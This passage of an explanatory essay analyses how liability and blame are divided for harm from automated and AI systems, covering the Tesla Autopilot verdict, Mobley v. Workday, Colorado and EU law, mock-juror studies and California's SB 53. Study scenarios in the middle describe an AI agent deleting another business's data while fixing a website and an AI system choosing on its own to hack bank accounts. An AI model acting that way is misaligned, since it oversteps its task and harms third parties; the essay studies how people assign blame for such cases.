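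Benavides Leon's family and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports. The jury set compensatory damages, the sum meant to make up for the harm, at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's part of the $129 million is

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million.

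The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, so Tesla owes about $243 million.

Florida abolished joint and several liability for most negligence cases in 2006, so the victims cannot collect McGee's 67% share from Tesla. That share is about $86 million, which few drivers could pay. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have pursued Tesla for nearly all of the $129 million, less any credit the law gave for McGee's settlement.

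The plaintiffs argued that three design choices made the car defective. Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads like this one, it checked their attention only through their hands on the wheel, and the automatic brakes did not respond to objects outside the car's lane. They also claimed that Tesla failed to warn drivers adequately.

Tesla's statements about Autopilot mattered to these claims because one of Florida's tests for a defective design is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. Bold advertising raises those expectations. Hanson Bridgett notes that Tesla made bold claims in its descriptions of Autopilot but maintained throughout the case that the feature was never a substitute for a driver's attention.

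The statements also bear on causation. McGee admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention, so his inattention was a but-for cause. But if he looked away because he believed the car would protect him, whatever led him to believe that was also a but-for cause. He told the jury that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. This argument is weaker if, according to Tesla, McGee never read the company's warnings, because a driver who ignored the manual may also have ignored Elon Musk's public statements, though the name "Autopilot" is harder to miss. The jury assigned Tesla a single 33% share, so we can't tell how much of it was for the car's design and how much for what the company had or hadn't told drivers.

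### Tesla's case against the verdict

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. It said that Musk's statements concerned what cars would do in the future and had prejudiced the jury. It also warned that the verdict would discourage manufacturers from introducing safety features, because any feature may embolden a few reckless drivers.

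The argument about other cars is strong against the claim over automatic braking. If no manufacturer could make a car stop for a vehicle parked off the road, it is hard to call Tesla's brakes defective for failing to do so. The argument is weaker against the other two design claims. Tesla objected that the plaintiffs' experts had not identified a comparable 2019 car with *all* the features they wanted, but since 2017 General Motors had sold a Cadillac whose Super Cruise system worked only on mapped highways and watched the driver's eyes with a camera. Those two features might have been enough. If McGee had been unable to turn on Autopilot on that road, he might have left his phone on the floor, or he might still have reached for it. The jury was entitled to decide which he would have done.

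Tesla's objections to the punitive damages are more promising. It argued that Florida law requires recklessness comparable to manslaughter, and that a state appeals court had rejected punitive damages on a nearly identical record earlier in 2025, in *Tesla v. Banner*. Florida also caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. Tesla wanted the court to subtract McGee's share before applying the cap, which would limit the award to about $128 million. If the court applied the cap to the full $129 million instead, the limit would be $387 million and would not reduce the award. Tesla also argued that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount it owes in compensation.

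The Washington Legal Foundation, an outside group, makes a less convincing argument in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026). It objects that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible. But the 67% is his share of the fault for one crash, and punitive damages depend on how Tesla behaved. One reckless decision could give a company a small share of the fault for each of many crashes. The real dispute is whether Tesla's conduct was that bad, which the foundation denies.

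Judge Beth Bloom upheld the whole verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the case is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). In July, the Chamber and other business groups urged the appeals court to reject any duty to adopt features not standard in the industry. If the court agrees, a manufacturer will have less reason to add a safeguard before its competitors do.

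The punitive damages also made going to trial more expensive for Tesla than settling. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). If it had owed only the $42.57 million in compensatory damages, going to trial would have saved it about $17 million before legal fees. With the punitive award, refusing the offer cost it more than $180 million.

### California's case over the names

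California challenged Tesla's marketing without having to prove that the marketing caused a crash. In 2022 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". An administrative law judge agreed that the marketing was deceptive and proposed suspending Tesla's licenses for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but gave the company time to change its marketing. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and in February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had also stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. The DMV did not suspend the licenses. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

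The DMV could act before anyone else was hurt, but its decision awarded no compensation, so buyers who want money have to sue. In a separate class action over Tesla's "self-driving" claims, the company has asked the Ninth Circuit to decertify the classes, arguing that nothing proves every member saw the statement on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*. A company whose exaggeration is in its product's name would have more trouble making that argument. These cases give developers a reason to choose a plainer name at the start, when changing it costs almost nothing.

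### Mobley v. Workday

McGee bought his car from the company that designed Autopilot, but a job applicant usually has no dealings with the company that built the screening software and may not know its name.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and never got one. He sued Workday instead of the employers. US laws against employment discrimination cover employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin in California rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but allowed Mobley to argue that it was the employers' agent. According to his complaint, employers let Workday's software decide which applicants to reject, which is traditionally part of an employer's job. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied,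 which made it plausible that no person had been involved. Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet, whose maker takes no part in the employer's decision.

In May 2025, Lin let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that Workday's software discriminated.

The agency theory lets applicants bring one lawsuit against the developer instead of many against employers. It gives developers a reason to test their tools for discrimination, since they can no longer assume that only their customers will be held liable. It also gives them a reason to leave rejections to the employer's staff. This would help applicants if the staff really made the decisions, but a developer might just add a button for staff to confirm the tool's rejections.

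The theory comes from discrimination law, so it would not make the hypothetical developer liable for a misread date. It might make the developer liable if the tool screened the insurer's own job applicants.

### Colorado's SB 26-189

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved on 14 May 2026, sets out how to divide fault in discrimination cases like Mobley's. It replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. The new law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and insurance. A tool that only makes recommendations can count if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

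If a plaintiff proves unlawful discrimination under state law, the court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. The law keeps existing rules on joint and several liability without adding new ones, and it does not shift fault to victims unless existing law already does. Suppose a Colorado court found that the invented claims tool discriminated by refusing people with two surnames. The court would compare the developer's fault in building the tool with the insurer's fault in using it. These rules would not cover the 300 ordinary wrong refusals, because a mistake about a date is not discrimination.

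A developer is liable under these rules only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these is enough to meet this condition. If a developer's manual prohibits using the tool to refuse claims but its brochure advertises automatic refusals, the developer has marketed that use and loses the protection. Developers therefore have a reason to make sure their sales staff and engineers describe the product consistently. They must also tell deployers about the tool's known limitations.

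The law also voids certain indemnity clauses, which are agreements by one company to cover another's liability. In the earlier example, if the insurer had agreed to cover everything the developer owed, the developer would owe nothing instead of £45,000. It would then save nothing by repairing the tool, even though the repair would prevent 225 of the 300 wrong refusals. A large insurer that now paid for everything could plausibly demand the repair or a lower price, but a small employer that has to accept a software company's standard terms is much less likely to do so.

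Colorado's ban covers only liability for a company's own part in discrimination. The ban does not stop a developer from seeking indemnity for a use it never intended, if it gave the deployer the required documentation. Either company can still buy insurance, which also weakens the incentive to fix a tool unless the premium rises with the risk.

After an unfavorable decision, a person can ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and not simply default to it. These requirements describe a reviewer's job well, but the invented insurer's adjusters could arguably meet them and still catch only one error in four, because the law sets no minimum catch rate.

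California's new rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, apply only when a business uses a tool's output without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A reviewer counts as involved only if they understand the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision. A Californian company can therefore avoid the rules by employing such a reviewer, and it will be tempted to claim that it has one. In Colorado, adding a reviewer does not by itself exempt a tool from the law.

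Most of Colorado's disclosure and review duties would probably not apply to the hypothetical insurer, because the law treats insurers already subject to the state's separate rules on insurance algorithms as compliant in their insurance business. The law also leaves out several parts of the 2024 law, including impact assessments and a duty of reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Without those requirements, a company has less reason to look for discrimination before someone sues.

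### Whether Colorado will enforce it

The law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, a date that was unchanged when Zweifel-Keegan wrote about it on 20 November 2026. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the disclosure and review duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix a violation. Victims of discrimination can still sue under existing laws.

A court order may delay enforcement, however. In April 2026, xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department moved to join the suit, its first intervention in a case against state regulation of AI, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The parties then agreed to a pause. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung's *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) bars the attorney general from investigating or penalizing violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on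 xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, which on its face includes SB 26-189.

xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request. If the order remains in force and the court takes until March to rule, the attorney general could never act on violations from January. The order does not bind private plaintiffs, so a developer that discriminated in January could still face a lawsuit.

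Businesses want more time as well. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that duties under the rules begin at least 12 months after the state publishes the final version. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this promise is not binding and the phrase is undefined. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to victims, who can't tell which violations the state will ignore.

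### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive takes a different approach to harm from defective software. It covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. If a company refuses to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, so Air Canada's silence about its chatbot would be risky in such a case. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

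Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by updates within their control, or by the lack of updates needed for safety. This gives them a reason to maintain software after selling it and to keep records of how it worked. A deployer that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. An insurer might therefore hesitate to retrain a tool it had bought, even if retraining would improve it.

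When several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive makes them jointly and severally liable. A third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, although the victim's own fault can. If a European court applied these rules to the Key Largo crash and found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation and would have to recover McGee's share from him. The directive provides no punitive damages, and European courts generally award far less for pain and suffering, so Tesla might still pay much less than it owes in Florida.

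The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination as such, so neither Mobley nor the insurer's 300 customers could use it. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people prove fault in other cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

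One of the insurer's refusals could still lead to a claim if it caused an injury. Suppose a customer needs urgent surgery abroad, the tool misreads the date on her certificate, and an adjuster approves the refusal. The hospital delays the operation, and the delay leaves her with a permanent disability. If she proved that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the delay, the developer would owe her full compensation, even if the adjuster should have caught the error.

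## Correct for errors people make when they assign blame

The liability rules all start from percentages of blame, such as the invented insurer's 60%, the developer's 30% and the customers' 10%. Jurors, judges or investigators have to choose these percentages, and their choices can depend on which parties are listed and how someone describes the system.

### When the AI system can't bear fault

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents, all of which cost the victim $100,000. In one, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later gave long excerpts to strangers because the company had trained it on users' uploads. In another, an AI agent assigned to fix a restaurant's slow website deleted the data of another business on the same server. The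 other two involved a weight-loss plan and a cloned voice used in a fake kidnapping. In every scenario, the deployer had also developed the system.

The participants first learned a simplified legal definition of fault, then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. After the researchers told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, the participants divided the fault again among the other three. In a third phase, they learned how liability rules would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more.

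At first, 36% of participants assigned the AI system some fault in at least one scenario. They did so in almost 40% of answers about the novel and the deleted data, where the company had contributed to the harm, but much less often in the other two scenarios. One participant assigned the agent 65% of the fault for deleting the data and declined to blame its company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". People who thought of everyday AI as having plans or feelings were hardly more likely to blame it, so reminding jurors that software has no mind would probably change little.

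The researchers wanted to know how participants reassigned the AI system's share of the blame once the system was off the list. They illustrate this with participants who gave the same first answer about the novel. The table shows two ways of reassigning the system's 15%, and then what one participant did.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
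| The deployer absorbs the AI system's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| One participant's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first measure, absolute leakage, compares the second answer with the row in which the deployer absorbs everything. The victim gained 15 points and the user gained 10, for a total of 25. This is more than the AI system had, because this participant also took 10 points from the deployer.

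The second measure, proportional leakage, allows for the growth needed when three shares fill the space left by a fourth. It multiplies each remaining share by 100 ÷ (100 − 15), which turns the deployer's 40% into 47.1%. By this measure, the victim gained 25 − 11.8 = 13.2 points and the user gained 45 − 41.2 = 3.8.

Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, 71 (73%) showed absolute leakage. The leakage went to the user in 31 answers, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. Two of the 97 had given the AI system all the fault, so there was nothing to rescale. Of the other 95, 26 (27%) still showed proportional leakage.

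The 73% measures error only if the deployer should inherit the AI system's whole share of the blame. One argument for this is that employers take on the fault of their employees. But enlarging every party's share in proportion isn't obviously a mistake, and US courts often do this with the share of a defendant who can't pay. The 27% is therefore better evidence that people shifted blame without a good reason, but no comparison group repeated the task with the AI system still on the list, and some people might have changed their answers anyway. Forgetting can't explain the changes, because the researchers showed people their first answers again.

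Under comparative fault, a shift like the one in the table would reduce the most the victim could recover from $90,000 to $75,000. If each defendant paid only its own share and the user had no money, the victim would collect $30,000 from the deployer instead of $55,000.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite Valerie Hans's research on civil juries, in which jurors held companies to a higher standard than individuals but were more suspicious of injured people. Both attitudes could affect the victim's compensation here, the first by raising it and the second by lowering it.

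### Jurors and the thresholds in liability rules

Some liability rules change the result abruptly at a threshold. For example, a victim who is 50% at fault may get nothing, while one who is 49% at fault gets $51,000 of a $100,000 loss. A juror who knows this has a reason to choose 49%.

In the third phase, most participants learned one of four such rules, and a calculator showed them what their percentages would mean in money. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the threshold, nine of them in the victim's favor. In a comparison group that learned only rules without thresholds, three of 131 answers did. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by an estimated 3.9 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 7.6).

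None of the participants who explained a crossing mentioned the rule or the money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, enough to make it liable for the whole compensation, and justified this by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, though the scenario contained no such assurance. A court that reads only the jurors' reasons would therefore miss this kind of adjustment.

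Crossings may be more common in real trials, because many participants had little opportunity to cross. Under contributory negligence, where any fault bars the victim from recovering damages, a juror can preserve the victim's recovery by reducing a small share of fault to zero. But only 23% of the relevant answers gave the victim between 1% and 20% of the fault to begin with. In a study of real verdicts, Eli Best and John Donohue found that juries were less likely to assign victims more than half the fault in states where that would bar recovery than in states without a bar, though those states may also differ in other ways.

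Nguyen and colleagues propose making everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. A victim could then collect the full compensation from the deployer even if the jury had shifted blame to a user with no money. The rule could lead jurors to invent some fault for a deployer that had done nothing wrong. Participants who learned this rule had assigned the deployer no fault in 58 answers, and they changed only two of those to assign some. This is reassuring, but with so few answers, the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 12%.

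The proposal would not help in the 23 cases where blame moved only to the victim, because the victim's share of the blame is deducted from the compensation before anyone pays. It also would not help a victim if the jury finds the deployer not at fault.

### Ratings in a bank-hacking scenario

In a verdict, the shares of blame have to add up to 100%. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) let people in the UK and US rate each party separately from 0 to 100, so blaming one more did not require blaming another less. In their main scenario, an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank after an exchange with a user.

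When Brown told the system to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 87 on average and the system's at 47. When he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and it chose hacking by itself, the ratings were 50 for him and 74 for the system. They barely changed, to 49 and 73, in a third version where he told the system only that he hoped to fund a political campaign, and it chose both the goal and the method. Participants' ratings of how far each party had caused the harm followed the same pattern.

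In the third result, participants blamed Brown about as much when he had not asked the system to do anything as when he had given it a careless instruction. This is a reason to doubt percentages set by intuition.

The researchers then reversed the roles, so the AI system gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. We can combine the new ratings with the earlier ones to compare a person and an AI system that did the same thing.

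| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Told the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked the bank on those instructions | 87 | 47 |
| Told the other to "generate money quickly" | 50 | 26 |
| Received that instruction and chose to hack | 94 | 74 |

Participants gave the human 20 to 40 points more for the same conduct. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free to depart from its instructions. That might justify the gap in the second row, but it explains the gap in the last row less well, because there the human and the AI system each chose the crime themselves. The reversed story is also rather strange, since the AI system wants money for its own political campaign, and this may have affected the ratings.

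In a further experiment, the researchers added the developer. In the version with the vague instruction, the developer had not tested the system's security adequately. Participants rated the developer 82, the AI system 68 and Brown 36. Brown's rating had been 50 when no developer was mentioned. The system's rating also fell slightly, but that drop could easily be chance.

The evidence that naming a developer protects the user is fairly weak. The drop in Brown's rating only just reached statistical significance (p = .044), and the new version also described him leaving the system unsupervised while he went shopping. If that detail had any effect, it should have made him look worse. When he had ordered the hacking himself, mentioning the developer did not reduce the blame he got.

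Participants also blamed the developer about equally whether it had skipped adequate testing (82) or had found the danger and released the system anyway (78). They did not excuse the developer for failing to look for problems, as an investigator who relies only on the disclosure test would.

### Why studies disagree about blaming machines

Earlier research is inconsistent on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) includes a story about a driver, Hank, whose brakes fail as he approaches a man on the road. Hank could steer into an empty lane but doesn't, and the car's software could overrule him but doesn't either. In the version published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues concluded that people blame the car less than the driver when both make mistakes.

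A 2021 study by Matija Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human drivers in every situation tested. In 2015 work on moral dilemmas, people blamed a robot more than a human for refusing to sacrifice one person to save others. A 2025 study of mental health care found little difference. Researchers also disagree about the results of what appears to be the same 2021 experiment. Carro and Lagnado cite it as showing less blame for a robot than for a person or company that made the same decision, while Nguyen and colleagues describe the ratings as relatively similar.

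Much of the disagreement may come from what each study compares. In the hacking experiments, the AI system that chose to hack received a blame score of 74, compared with 50 for the user who had prompted it and 94 for a person who made the same choice. A writer could therefore accurately report either that people blame AI more than humans or that they blame it less, depending on the comparison.

How the question is asked also matters. About three-quarters of the mock jurors' answers assigned the AI system no fault, while participants in the hacking study gave it high ratings. The accidents were different, but the mock jurors had also learned a legal definition of fault and had a fixed total to divide. An investigator who surveys staff or the public about an incident should expect the definition and the answer format to affect the results.

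### Questions that put blame in order

In 2014, the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues proposed the path model of blame, which describes the questions people ask before they blame someone. People first ask whether the person caused the harm, and then whether the person meant to. If so, blame depends on the person's reasons, since a good reason can excuse a deliberate act. If not, people ask whether the person should have prevented the harm and whether they could have.

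At the invented insurer, the adjuster had a duty to catch a wrong refusal but perhaps not the ability, because the review needed 15 minutes and the adjuster got two. The manager who set the two-minute limit had both the duty and the ability. The model therefore predicts more blame for the manager, even though the adjuster's name is on the file.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the model by asking their mock jurors about these factors before the jurors assigned percentages of fault. The analysis compared pairs of parties that had caused the harm unintentionally. When the model ranked one party above the other, jurors gave it at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with 58% if the percentages were shuffled at random. When the model ranked two parties equally, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs, compared with 27% by chance.

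The questions can therefore help an investigator check who deserves more blame, but not calculate each person's share. An investigator who assigns more fault to the adjuster than to the manager should explain what the adjuster could have done in two minutes, but can't derive a figure like 60% or 70% from yes-or-no answers. The experiment also doesn't show that the questions make people fairer, because everyone answered them and there was no comparison group.

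### The moral crumple zone and the Tempe crash

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame for a failure in a complicated automated system can wrongly fall on the nearest human operator, even though the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, where the control room gave operators misleading information, and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

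She also applied the idea to a more recent case. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Within days, a newspaper quoted the local police chief as saying that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against Vasquez were possible.

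The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not assign blame. According to its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The system's design did not allow emergency braking to reduce the impact once a crash was unavoidable. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. Vasquez was looking toward her phone, near the bottom of the center console, and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg.

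The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to KQED's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019). Only the operator, Vasquez, faced prosecution, on a charge of negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

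A good objection to calling Vasquez a moral crumple zone is that the board found an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, who needed information that the system had hidden from them, she only had to look at the road. Elish wrote before the final report came out, though she mentioned concerns that the driver might have been looking at her phone or streaming a show.

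In Elish's favor, the same report calls long periods of distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and says Uber neither adequately recognized this risk nor controlled it. After the crash, Uber let Volvo's warning and braking systems run while its own system was driving, so this safeguard was evidently practical. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) points out that the nearest operator's failure to intervene is often the most visible cause, and recommends asking whether the job demanded too much of that person. Watching the road for a whole shift in which almost nothing happens may be too much to ask, even if watching it for a minute is not.

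Comparing Vasquez with other operators would have helped to settle this. Her car had a camera facing the driver's seat. If footage from Uber's other test drives showed that most operators often looked at their phones, the main problem would be the job and its supervision. If nearly all of them watched the road, she would deserve more of the blame.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) still presents the Tempe case as a moral crumple zone, and applies the term "whether or not the operator's agency contributes to avoiding failure". This is too broad, because the term no longer distinguishes unfair blame from fair blame if it also covers operators who could have prevented the harm. The Tempe case is a weak example of someone taking the blame for events outside her control, but a much better example of one person facing criminal charges for a crash to which several organizations had contributed.

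Elish expects operators to become crumple zones, taking the blame for a system's failure, mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicized accidents. After the Therac-25 overdoses, the New York Times instead blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. The operators had no way to see that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer.

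The recent experiments neither confirm nor refute her idea. Some mock jurors shifted blame to the user, but participants in the hacking study blamed the careless user less than either the AI system or the developer. Neither study included an employee whose job was to check the system, like Vasquez or the insurer's adjusters.

### Whether an organization's wording changes the blame

How an organization describes its system could also influence blame. The best test would keep the harm the same, vary a product name, a disclaimer or a promise of human review, and measure blame. Neither the mock-juror study nor the hacking study did this. The disclaimer studies summarized in *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) mostly concern trust, and people who trust a system less won't necessarily blame its maker less. Some of those studies found that disclaimers make people more cautious, while others found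 that experienced users ignore them.

Two results suggest that wording could matter. When Carro and Lagnado described the same hacking system to another group as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had given the same vague instruction. In the other result, the mock juror raised the deployer's share to 51% after imagining an assurance about the manuscript. That juror may only have been looking for a reason to cross the threshold, but evidently thought a promise would be a convincing one.

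It isn't clear how the insurer's promise that "a trained adjuster reviews every refusal" would affect blame. People might blame the insurer more for breaking it, but they might also blame the adjuster more, because the promise draws attention to a person who was supposed to catch the error.

An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Participants would all read about the same wrong refusal from the invented insurer, but would be randomly assigned to see this promise, the statement "our systems may make mistakes", or neither. If blame ratings vary about as much as in the hacking study, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups would take roughly 140 people per group, or 420 in all.

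### Corrections worth trying

The simplest correction is to list the people and organizations that can bear fault before assigning percentages. Suppose an assessor at the invented insurer assigns 40% of the fault for a wrong refusal to the tool, 30% to the adjuster, 20% to the insurer and 10% to the customer. A colleague then points out that a tool can't bear fault. If the assessor scales up the other shares in proportion, the customer's share rises to 17%, and the customer recovers about £417 of the £500 instead of £450. The developer still pays nothing because the assessor left it out of the original split.

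With the developer on the list from the start, the assessor has to decide who was responsible for the tool's errors. Suppose the assessor gives 30 of the tool's 40 points to the developer and 10 to the insurer, which bought the tool without testing it. The adjuster's 30 points also count toward the insurer, as her employer. The insurer then has 20 + 10 + 30 = 60% of the blame, the developer 30% and the customer still 10%. The insurer's own records should still show the adjuster's share separately, since a decision about disciplining her depends on what she did herself.

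This correction is sensible but untested. Every mock juror rated the AI system before learning that it could bear no fault, so we don't know whether a shorter list at the start would have protected victims. The hacking study offers some support for part of the idea, since mentioning the developer lowered the blame on a careless user.

A judge could also tell jurors who is responsible for an AI system's share of the fault. The mock jurors heard only that the system could not bear fault, and had to work out where its share belonged. Courts already do something similar with employees. In the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, which Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court added the two to make 64%. The experiments did not test such an instruction. It would also need an exception for cases where a user deliberately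 misused the system, because blaming the deployer would then be unfair.

Hiding the financial consequences from the people who set the percentages would probably make only a small difference, since few mock jurors crossed a threshold after seeing those consequences. It might also lead a juror who doesn't know that 50% means no compensation to choose 50% because it is a round number.

Another check is to imagine a person in the machine's place. The insurer's managers could ask how they would divide the blame if a junior clerk had prepared the 400 wrong recommendations. If they would expect a supervisor to notice the clerk's errors within a month, they should explain why nobody noticed the tool's. The role-swap experiment shows that this substitution can change people's ratings by 20 points or more. It does not show which rating is fairer, and the researchers did not test whether the substitution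 improves judgments.

Finally, investigators can wait before assigning blame. The police chief commented on the Tempe crash about 20 months before the final report. Whether waiting makes blame more accurate is also untested, and waiting can be hard on victims, who may need their money sooner. The insurer can avoid most of that hardship by paying the customers it wrongly refused as soon as it confirms the errors, then arguing with the developer about each side's share of the blame.

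## Judge AI developers' own safety promises

AI developers also make promises about who checks their systems and how. They publish safety frameworks that describe how they will handle dangerous capabilities, reports on the tests they ran on each new model, and usage policies that list what customers may not do. An investigator can judge these by the same steps as the insurer's sentence about adjusters, starting with the exact words and their dates. But here the people harmed may never have read the promise or used the product.

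### Commitments, descriptions, forecasts and aspirations

Different kinds of statements can turn out to be false in different ways. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 contained a commitment. OpenAI described its practice when it defended its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (reported in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). xAI made a forecast when it explained why Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions. OpenAI's reply to a federal investigation included an aspiration (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

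| Kind of statement | Example | What would make it false or broken |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Anthropic: "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Anthropic trains or deploys such a model without them |
| Description of practice | OpenAI: the model "completed our full testing and governance process" | Someone skipped part of the process |
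| Forecast | xAI: "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" | Nobody was working on a fix, or xAI had no reason to expect one |
| Aspiration | OpenAI: "safety remains a top priority" | Almost nothing, short of internal documents that rank safety near the bottom |

A commitment is legally binding only if it can be enforced under a law or contract, or by a regulator. Anthropic's was voluntary when the company made it, while OpenAI has at least one that was binding from the start. OpenAI signed an agreement requiring an internal committee to review each model's safety when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico.

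A ban on hacking in an AI developer's usage policy is a rule for customers. It becomes a promise to the public, including the people those customers might hack, only if the developer also claims to detect and stop violations.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, turns some of these statements into legal duties. Its main provision, section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, applies to large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Each developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, uses outside assessors, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. With each new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

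The developer decides how strict its framework will be. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains the idea as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be. A company may also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The provision sets no standard for a good justification.

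SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't extend to the duty to comply, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could escape a charge of making false statements and still face a penalty for breaching it.

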